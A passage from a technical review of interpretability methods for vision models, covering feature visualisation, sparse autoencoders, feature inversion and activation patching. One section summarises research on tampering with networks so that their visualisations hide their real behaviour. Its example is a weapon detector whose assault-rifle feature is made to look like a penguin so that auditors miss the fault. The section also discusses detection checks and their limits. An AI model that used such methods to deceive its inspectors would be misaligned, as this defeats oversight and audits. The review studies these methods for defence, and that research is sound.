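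With photographs, every model scored around 80%. The ViTs did slightly worse than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Neither scale nor accuracy on ImageNet made units easier to interpret.

A follow-up in the same study matters more for reliability. The standard task uses photographs from the ends of a unit's activation range. For two convolutional networks, the researchers instead drew the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile. Such a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of ImageNet does, but around 13,000 training photographs activate it more. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Learning what activates a unit most strongly told people little about how it responds to nearly all other images.

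Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in the two-choice task (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026). They replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on ViT-B/32. Apparently they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out one answer.

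Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, with a gain of about 26 points against 23 for ResNet-50. This correction assumes that ruling out answers helps people just as much when they also have useful images, which nobody has checked. In both comparisons, the three-point gap is weak evidence for ranking either model above the other.

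Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others. In one, participants studied a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active on a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons, whose legibility in newer models is disputed. The analysis covered six ViTs and about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

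| Model | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP (trained on image-text pairs, like CLIP) | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B outperformed all four newer models of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. This is a good reason not to accept a picture just because its meaning seems obvious.

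Features confined to a small region were easier to understand, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between how local a model's features were and its clicking score. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three vision benchmarks, and concluded that the two are independent. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 and six models are too few to distinguish a moderate trade-off from none. Participants saw synthetic images and photographs together, so the study doesn't settle which helps more in a ViT.

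### Pictures unrelated to what the unit does

In all of these experiments, nobody had altered the networks to mislead the viewer. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how they process photographs.

Their first method works because a synthetic image looks different from a photograph at every stage of the search. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 to tell the two apart and switch the altered units' behaviour. On photographs, an altered unit might respond to feathers, as the original did. During feature visualisation, it is connected to a different unit, and the picture shows a doughnut. They used a slightly different version to make units display the Mona Lisa. After they altered every visualisation in the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744% because the classifier occasionally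 made mistakes.

The second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers gave a ResNet-50 extra units that stay inactive until activation exceeds the range photographs produce. Feature visualisation then produced nearly the same image for all 512 units in one layer, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Both networks were convolutional and contained extra parts that an inspector might notice. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne et al., 2024) showed that retraining can falsify visualisations in ViTs too, without changing the architecture. In one test, a weapon detector built on CLIP's ViT-L wrongly classified assault rifles as harmless. The picture for its assault-rifle feature came to resemble a penguin, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the fault.

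The test photographs that most activated the feature revealed the manipulation. When Bareeva and colleagues compared the top 100 before and after the manipulation, the Jaccard overlap was 0.84 out of 1, and none of the 100 showed that species of penguin. They recommend this check as a defence, but it needs suitable labelled images, and Geirhos and colleagues cite other work in which researchers manipulated the top photographs too. Newer visualisation methods may not help either, since Bareeva and colleagues have preliminary evidence that their manipulation also works against MACO.

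Most analysts study models that nobody has tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each class in the last layer and recorded which units it activated on the way there. For each layer they then calculated

$$\frac{s_{\text{synthetic}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

where each $s$ is the average rank correlation between two sets of activations. $s_{\text{synthetic}}$ compares photographs of a class with the synthetic image for that class, $s_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a class, and $s_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs from different classes. A value of 1 means that the synthetic cat activates the same units as a real cat does, to the extent that real cats resemble each other. A value of 0 means that it resembles a real cat no more than an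 aeroplane does.

The value was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The mismatch therefore extended into layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects, where a good drawing of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the two can differ in low-level features, since a drawing without a photograph's textures is still recognisably a cat. The test covered one visualisation method on one convolutional network, so how ViTs would do is unknown.

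### What the maximum says about the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better pictures would not remove the underlying problem. Suppose the method works perfectly and returns the images $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ that activate a unit least and most, with the activations $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. Call this information $\Phi(f)$. A user wants to predict the activation on other images and applies some rule $D$ to $\Phi(f)$. A lazy rule is to guess the midpoint every time, which is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. The theorem says that for any rule $D$ and any $f$ in certain families of functions, the same family contains another function $f'$ with $\Phi(f')=\Phi(f)$ and

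$$\sup_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

So no rule can guarantee a smaller error than the lazy rule. The families include neural networks in general, networks trained in the usual way to minimise average error, and functions that only increase.

A unit that responds only to brightness shows why. Its activation is 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one, and never decreases as the image gets brighter. It might stay near 0 until the image is almost white, or jump to nearly 1 as soon as the image is no longer black. The visualisation would be the same in both cases, but on a mid-grey image the first unit would be nearly off and the second nearly fully on. A second theorem shows that the user can't even be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees exist for very simple functions, such as a linear function of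 one input, but a unit in a ViT is far more complex.

These results concern the worst case, so visualisations may still be informative about networks people actually train. The participants who scored 82% clearly learned something from them. But those participants were judging extreme images, and the advantage nearly vanished at the 99th percentile, as one would expect if the maximum is a poor guide to the rest of the range. The same reasoning applies to the top photographs, which also come from one end of the range. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that analysts should use feature visualisation to explore and not to confirm, and should always combine it with other methods.

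### Rebuilding the image from a layer

In feature inversion, the analyst trains a second network to rebuild a photograph from the activations that the photograph produces at a particular layer. Anything the layer has discarded should be blurred or wrong in the reconstruction.

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, split the model into modules and trained a separate inverse for each. If $x_j$ is the output of module $j$, its inverse $g_j$ minimises the expected value of $\lVert x_{j-1} - g_j(x_j)\rVert^2$, and chaining the inverses gives the picture:

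$$\hat{x}_0 = g_1(g_2(\cdots g_j(x_j)))$$

For DETR, a transformer that finds and labels the objects in a scene, the modular version used 96 million parameters, compared with 358 million for the older approach of training a full inverse from every stage. The modular version had a larger pixel error at DETR's later stages, but its pictures showed more recognisable objects. The older approach tended to fill gaps with grey, because an average colour keeps the expected error low.

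The ViT retained much of the information in the image. Its own classifier correctly labelled 60% of images rebuilt from the final encoder output, compared with 84% of those rebuilt from the initial patch embedding. DETR replaced details with more typical ones. In its reconstructions, a bus that the researchers had recoloured blue was red, and a man wearing a tie was also wearing a suit.

The suit also shows the main weakness of inversion. The inverse network has learned what images usually look like, so it fills in missing details. A viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether the suit was encoded in DETR's activations or added by the inverse network. As with a probe, the information an inverse network recovers may not affect the model's answer.

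Rathjens and colleagues therefore tested the models' behaviour by recolouring whole images, because the pictures suggested that DETR should cope better with unusual colours. The ViT's accuracy fell, but DETR's detection score did not. The two models do different tasks on different datasets, so the comparison doesn't prove that discarding colour made DETR robust. But the drop in the ViT's accuracy is direct evidence about one distribution shift, which the pictures had led the researchers to test.

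### From a picture to a claim of reliability

Ghiasi and colleagues used visualisations in the same way. They noticed that synthetic images from ViTs had more detailed backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, and wondered whether ViTs make more use of the background. To test this, they covered the main object in ImageNet photographs and measured how accurately the models classified what remained. The ViTs did consistently better than the convolutional networks. This result supports the claim that ViTs make more use of background cues, and that support doesn't depend on what the synthetic images looked like.

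A visualisation can provide evidence that a model uses a known shortcut, but little evidence that the shortcut is absent. If a unit's picture shows grass, an analyst has reason to test the model on collies photographed on carpet. If none of the pictures show grass, the model may still rely on it, because the regulariser may have hidden the cue, a unit may respond to grass below its maximum activation, or several units may represent it together. A visualisation also can't show that the model used the right evidence to classify a particular photograph, since it doesn't involve that photograph. It can suggest an adversarial attack to try or a distribution shift to test, but it doesn't measure accuracy or failure rate.

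## Sparse autoencoders and the features they extract

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, called a feature, stands for one property a person can name, such as grass or blue feathers. An analyst can see which features are active on a photograph, then change one and run the rest of the model. Researchers first used SAEs widely on language models, and now also train them on general image encoders and on medical and driving models.

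### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be the activation vector of one token, with $d$ entries. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this standard form:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder produces $f(x)$, which has one entry per feature and many more entries than $x$. ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's entry in $f(x)$. Training minimises

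$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sum of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises them. Without that penalty, the SAE could reconstruct $x$ using hundreds of features at once, none of which would need to be interpretable.

Many SAEs use a top-$k$ rule instead of the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $f(x)$ and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst chooses the number of active features directly. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ tokens, which lets a crowded patch use more than $k$ features and a patch of plain sky use fewer.

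Suppose an activation has two entries and the dictionary has four features: "fur" at (1, 0), "grass" at (0, 1), "wheel" at (−1, 0) and "writing" at (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions, with no biases. For the activation (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1, −3 and −1, which ReLU changes to 3, 1, 0 and 0. With $k = 2$, the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), which matches the activation exactly. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only the "fur" score, so the feature list omits "grass" even though it is still in the model's activation, and the decoder returns (3, 0), with a squared error of 1.

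### Why the dictionary is larger than the layer

The example fits four features into two numbers. Researchers call this superposition, and it is the usual reason for giving an SAE more features than the layer has neurons. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

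Features that share an entry can interfere with each other. If fur and a wheel appear in the same patch with equal strength, the first entry of the toy activation is zero, as though neither were there. A model can still work well if the two rarely occur together. The first entry is polysemantic because it responds to both fur and wheels. An SAE is meant to give each its own entry.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however, because features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with the neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If the only two features lie along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both features. A rotation would separate the features without a larger dictionary.

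### Editing a feature to test its label

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on layer 11 of two ViT-B/16 models, CLIP and DINOv2. To test what a feature does, they encoded the activation, changed the feature's value and decoded the result. They then added back the original reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, and passed the edited activation to the rest of the computation. This keeps the SAE's reconstruction error from disturbing the model, but it also preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture. In the toy example with $k = 1$, this means that no edit to the features could remove the grass.

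The researchers selected the wing in a photograph that CLIP classified as a blue jay, and the SAE's example images suggested a "blue feathers" feature. Suppressing this feature changed CLIP's classification to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" feature on every patch of a beach scene. A linear patch classifier then labeled the sandy patches "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the other patches barely changed.

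Both edits had the effect expected from the feature's label, which is much better evidence than a set of matching photographs. But they are single cases that the researchers found by exploring images interactively. They do not show how often such edits work, or how much an equally large change to an unrelated feature would affect the answer.

Stevens and colleagues also compared what CLIP and DINOv2 represent. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car crashes in both photographs and cartoons. The closest DINOv2 candidate for a "Brazil" feature fired most strongly on lamps. They concluded that training on text gives CLIP abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks. The evidence about CLIP is stronger than the evidence about DINOv2, because DINOv2 may represent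 concepts that the SAE missed or spread over several features.

### How much of CLIP can be steered

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured the effects of such edits across thousands of features in CLIP's ViT-B/32. They compared each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 concept names and converted the similarities into probabilities. Then they set one feature to a high value on every patch and recorded how the probabilities changed. Written out over the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, the steerability of feature $f$ is

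$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \left(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\right)^2$$

where $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ are the probabilities of concept $v$ for image $i$ before and after the edit. A feature that moves almost all the probability onto one concept scores close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten concepts, it scores about 0.1, which was the researchers' threshold for calling a feature steerable.

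Of 12,000 features sampled in layer 11, 1,322 were steerable, including about 100 that sent all the probability to one concept. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features were steerable, a proportion similar to that for neurons. Steering features reached about 550 of the 5,000 concepts, compared with about 50 for neurons. This advantage comes from the size of the dictionary and not the quality of the individual features, since there were 64 features for every neuron but only 11 times as many reachable concepts.

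Steerability also measures a feature's effect under extreme conditions. Joseph and colleagues used a value of 150, beyond which increases changed nothing, and they note that this may push activations far outside their normal range. A feature that can force the answer "dragon" at that strength may have little effect on an ordinary photograph. The score also doesn't measure whether the words a feature promotes are related in meaning, so a feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can count as steerable.

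The dictionary was also less sparse than those for language models. One SAE with the $L_1$ penalty used 300 to 700 features on each image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token for other researchers' SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. The number depends partly on $\lambda$, so the difference between images and text may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a complete account of one patch would involve several hundred features.

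### Removing shortcuts and written words

Joseph and colleagues then used features to remove known shortcuts. They selected features that were more active when the unwanted cue was present, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst. The cue was blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task was to classify gender, and the background in Waterbirds.

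| Test | Before | After, best layer | After, with small losses allowed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 77.78% | 81.11% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 22.43% | 24.61% | 36.6% |

The results in the last column come from edits that were allowed to lower accuracy on other groups by up to 4%. The gains under the stricter condition are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, in which case the edit would have corrected six more of them. On Waterbirds, the edit had no effect on the worst group in seven of the 12 layers, and the gain of two points comes from the best layer, a choice that tends to overstate the effect. Even under the relaxed condition, the model misclassified almost two thirds of the worst group, so it still relied heavily on the background or on something that varied with it.

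Results were better for typographic attacks. The researchers added synthetic writing to photographs and found 495 features associated with it, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting these features to zero raised accuracy on all three attack benchmarks and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. They compared this intervention with Defense-Prefix, which inserts a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text encoder.

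| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing the features beat the existing defence by one point on one benchmark, and combining the two methods was best or tied for best on all three. These results are good evidence that the features help the writing affect the output. They aren't evidence of security, because the test sets are fixed and an attacker who knew about the defence could look for writing that activates other features.

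### Where a feature fires and what made it fire

Analysts usually label a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. In a ViT this can mislead, because attention moves information between tokens. By a late layer, the token for a patch of floor may carry information about a face on the other side of the picture.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "despair" feature in CLIP's ViT-L/14 that was most active on a patch of floor in the background, so a label based on that patch alone would have been wrong. They traced the activation back through the SAE and the model's layers to the input patches, and attributed most of it to spilled pills. The feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

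They checked these attributions with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds patches of the photograph in order of importance. If the ranking is right, the feature's activation should recover after only a few patches. Across the layers tested, ranking patches by these attributions restored activation faster than ranking them by where the feature fired. Of the four attribution methods they compared, AttnLRP, which is designed for transformers, did best. A few patches on a blank image are an unusual input, so the test is more reliable for comparing methods than for measuring how the feature behaves in a complete photograph.

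Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, they found few features that activated most strongly on patches away from what caused the activation, and all of those fired on the class token. The share of such features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. This is a subjective count from a small sample, but it suggests that the usual way of labelling features works for most of them and fails most often in the late layers, which hold abstract concepts such as "three" or "knight in armour".

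A feature labelled "dog" might respond to a whole dog or only to a patch of fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tried to separate the two cases by making two crops of the same photograph, one shifted one patch right and down. The pixels in the overlapping region are identical, and only their positions and the surrounding border differ. For each feature, they measured how far its activation moved within that region and averaged the result over the five images that activated it most. They treat features that stay in place as local and those that jump as global.

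In three CLIP models, between 15% and 32% of features counted as global. These features fired mainly on the high-norm outlier tokens, whose positions also jumped when the crop moved. In ViT-B/16, global features had an average activation of 83.45 on outlier tokens and 1.66 on other tokens. However, a jump doesn't directly show that a feature draws on the whole image, because moving the crop also changes each patch's position vector.

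Ro and colleagues then removed each group and trained new linear classifiers on what was left. Removing the local features lowered a measure of how well the classifiers outlined objects from about 26 to 12 in ViT-B/16, and by more than a third in the other two models. Removing the global features slightly improved ImageNet accuracy in all three models, but removing the local features also improved accuracy in the high-resolution ViT-L, from 80.69% to 82.89%. Like other probe results, these come from newly trained classifiers, so they do not show which features CLIP's own output depends on.

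### Turning an edited feature back into a picture

Two features can fire on the same patches of the same photographs and still represent different things, such as the presence of spots and how densely they are packed. Top photographs can't separate them. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, a paper from November 2026, addressed this by changing a feature and decoding the edited activations into an image. For patch $p$ and feature $j$, the edit is

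$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,j}\,w_j$$

where $h_p$ is the patch's activation, $z_{p,j}$ is how active the feature is there, and $w_j$ is its direction in the decoder. Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature and higher values strengthen it. The researchers edited only the patches that held most of the feature's activation, ran the last layer, and used a separate pretrained decoder to produce the picture. If the spots spread out as $\gamma$ falls, the feature probably concerns their density.

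The decoder cannot use the class token, so Gu and colleagues interpreted a class-token feature by using gradients to find the patch features that most influenced it, then editing those together. They report that this changed the target feature more consistently than following the full gradient did.

To measure how much the pictures help, they gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features and asked which of two new photographs would activate each feature more. They repeated this with two encoders on four datasets. For DINOv3 features on a dataset of North American birds, accuracy was 62.8% with a written description and 66.3% with the photographs that activated the feature most. Adding photographs that barely activated the feature raised accuracy to 73.0%, and adding the reconstructions raised it to 74.8%.

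The last step raised the score by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. Adding weakly activating photographs, which needs no decoder, raised it by 1.7 to 6.9 points. So the reconstructions add some information, but less than the weakly activating photographs do. As with feature inversion, the decoder may also add details of its own to the picture. An AI model was the judge, so people might benefit more or less.

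### Different runs, different dictionaries

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites work that found exactly this. One way to measure agreement is to pair every feature $d_j$ in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that makes the average similarity as high as possible:

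$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\left(d_j,\ d'_{\pi(j)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their features.

Separate training runs can produce different dictionaries because the loss rewards good reconstruction with few active features, and many dictionaries may do almost equally well. One might contain a single "dog" feature where another has "collie" and "poodle". This matters most for claims that something is absent, because a run that yields no grass feature might be followed by one that does. A positive finding is more secure, since an analyst can test a direction by editing the model's activations, regardless of how it was found.

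Archetypal SAEs, which researchers proposed in 2025 for vision models, try to reduce this variation by restricting the dictionary. Each feature's direction has to be a weighted average of real activations $a_i$:

$$d_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1$$

An ordinary SAE can learn directions far from anything the model produces, and different runs can learn different ones. The restriction rules out these distant directions. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from the average so that the SAE can still reconstruct activations well. Neither agreement between runs nor a legible dictionary shows that the features are correct. A restriction can lead every run to the same mistake, and SAEs can extract plausible features even from networks with random weights.

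Block-sparse dictionaries address another source of variation between runs. Some properties, such as the orientation of an edge, vary continuously and may occupy a plane instead of a single direction. An ordinary SAE has to cover that plane with several features, and each run may divide it at different angles. A block-sparse dictionary puts directions into groups and penalises $\sum_g \lVert f_g \rVert_2$, where $f_g$ holds the activations in group $g$, so that whole groups switch on or off. Rotating a group's directions and activations together changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. The individual directions are therefore still arbitrary, but two runs can recover the same plane. The analyst has to choose the group size in advance, and a plane is harder to name than a direction.

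### Whether dictionaries are needed at all

The case for SAEs assumes that a model's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly are not. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron famous, but now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The 2020 paper also showed a car feature apparently stored across a set of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

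The essay attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's late layers to the network's architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons easily interpretable. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks mixed unrelated things because they ran out of neurons, the smaller networks should have mixed them more.

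Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron takes on new jobs that extend its original one. A neuron in a language model that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. According to the essay, these figures depend on how many weak activations an analyst counts.

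Other work on language models supports parts of this argument. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, found that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues in which subject-verb agreement circuits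 built from neurons were about as sparse and faithful as those built from SAE features.

The news report on the essay quotes three researchers who think it claims too much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

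A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) gave a more specific reply in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had tested sparsity in one language model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The group allowed the same rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron were fully interpretable, a single prediction could still involve too many to follow. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neurons have one main function.

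Much of the disagreement may arise because the two sides mean different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons. The SAEs of Joseph and colleagues and the method Stevens and colleagues describe both take their input from the residual stream. A dictionary could be necessary there even if MLP neurons are interpretable. Interpretable MLP neurons would also fit the clearer visualisations that Ghiasi and colleagues got from the wide MLP layer of ViTs.

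The essay's evidence from vision is about a convolutional network, and even in that kind of network, SAEs have found features that studying neurons alone did not show. Joseph and colleagues cite work by Gorton in which an SAE revealed curve detectors that earlier studies of InceptionV1 had missed. Weaker activations are also hard to interpret, as Zimmermann and colleagues' test at the 99th percentile showed. A neuron can have one obvious function when it activates strongly and still affect many decisions when it activates weakly, in ways that nobody has described.

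It may also be possible to build models that need no dictionary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model trained with the top-$k$ rule inside its own MLPs, and most of the model's neurons have a single meaning. Researchers can also use this model to test SAEs, because they know which features a good dictionary should recover. For a fair comparison in existing ViTs, researchers would separately remove the neurons and the SAE features most closely tied to the same shortcut and see which edit works better. Joseph and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, where removing neurons did not improve worst-group accuracy in any of the 12 layers. But their "neurons" were entries of the residual stream, so the result doesn't show how well removing neurons inside the MLPs would work.

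## Activation patching and ablation on images

Activation patching and ablation act directly on a model's heads, MLPs and tokens, so unlike edits to SAE features, they aren't limited to what a dictionary has captured. Patching copies an activation from a run on one image into a run on another. Ablation replaces an activation with something uninformative, such as zero or an average. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the change in the output measures how much the altered part mattered.

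### One patching experiment

Suppose an analyst wants to know which parts of a ViT make it prefer "Border collie" to "tabby cat" on the collie photograph. She needs a second, corrupted image that lacks the relevant information, and three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run the model on the clean image and store its activations.
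2. Run it on the corrupted image and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted image again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one head, with the value stored in step 1.

The usual measure is the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}_{\text{collie}} - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{cat}}$. The share that the patch recovers is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

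If the logit difference is 6 on the clean image, −2 on the corrupted image and 4 after the patch, then $R = (4 + 2)/(6 + 2)$, or 75%. Repeating step 3 for every head shows which heads matter most, and some researchers then patch every connection between heads to find whole circuits.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to accuracy, because many parts each add a little to the logits and accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. But the logit difference can also improve when a patch merely damages the model. In the example, a patch that made the two logits equal would bring the difference to 0, which counts as 25% recovered even though the model has recovered no information about collies. They therefore advise checking the individual logits as well.

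Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patched a ViT-B/32 that they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. In their main example, the clean image had two shapes and the corrupted image had only one of them. Copying the missing shape's tokens into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the tokens of the shape in both images had the same effect. That shape's pixels were identical in the two images, so by then its tokens must have held information about the rest of the image. Copying the class token changed the answer only in the last layers.

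By the middle layers, linear probes recovered the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy, although patching that token there did not change the answer. They were equally accurate on the shapes' tokens in the last layers, where those tokens no longer affected the answer, but much less accurate on them in the middle layers, where they did. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding to the class token in the middle layers, which would override a patch made there. They call this explanation preliminary, but the mismatch between the probes' accuracy and the tokens' effect on the answer still demonstrates the weakness of probes noted earlier.

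### Two directions of patching

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to illustrate that these tests can give different results.

Suppose a late head raises the collie logit only if one earlier head has detected pointed ears and another has detected a long snout. Restoring only one of these signals in the corrupted run does nothing, because the other is still missing, so the test of sufficiency misses both earlier heads. The test of necessity finds both, because corrupting either signal lowers the logit. Now suppose that either signal is enough on its own. The test of sufficiency then finds both heads, because restoring either signal recovers the answer,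 but the test of necessity misses them, because corrupting one signal leaves the other intact.

Sufficiency can also be trivial. An activation from a late layer contains the results of all the earlier layers' computation on the clean image. Copying the class token after the last layer will always recover 100%, but this shows nothing about how the model recognised the dog.

Backup components are a related problem. In language models, removing an important head often makes later heads compensate, so the removed head looks less useful than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later heads made up about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that contributes 2 to the logit difference would appear to contribute 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect compensation in many later heads across several model families.

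Backup heads are also easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of ranking heads to find eight known backups in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed scored 0.94.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these heads constantly counteract the main head, in proportion to its signal, rather than switching on when it is removed. Removing the main head therefore also removes the counteracting effect. Seven of the ten heads they could test in a well-studied GPT-2 small circuit fitted this description. Under either explanation, removing the main head changes the output by less than that head's own contribution.

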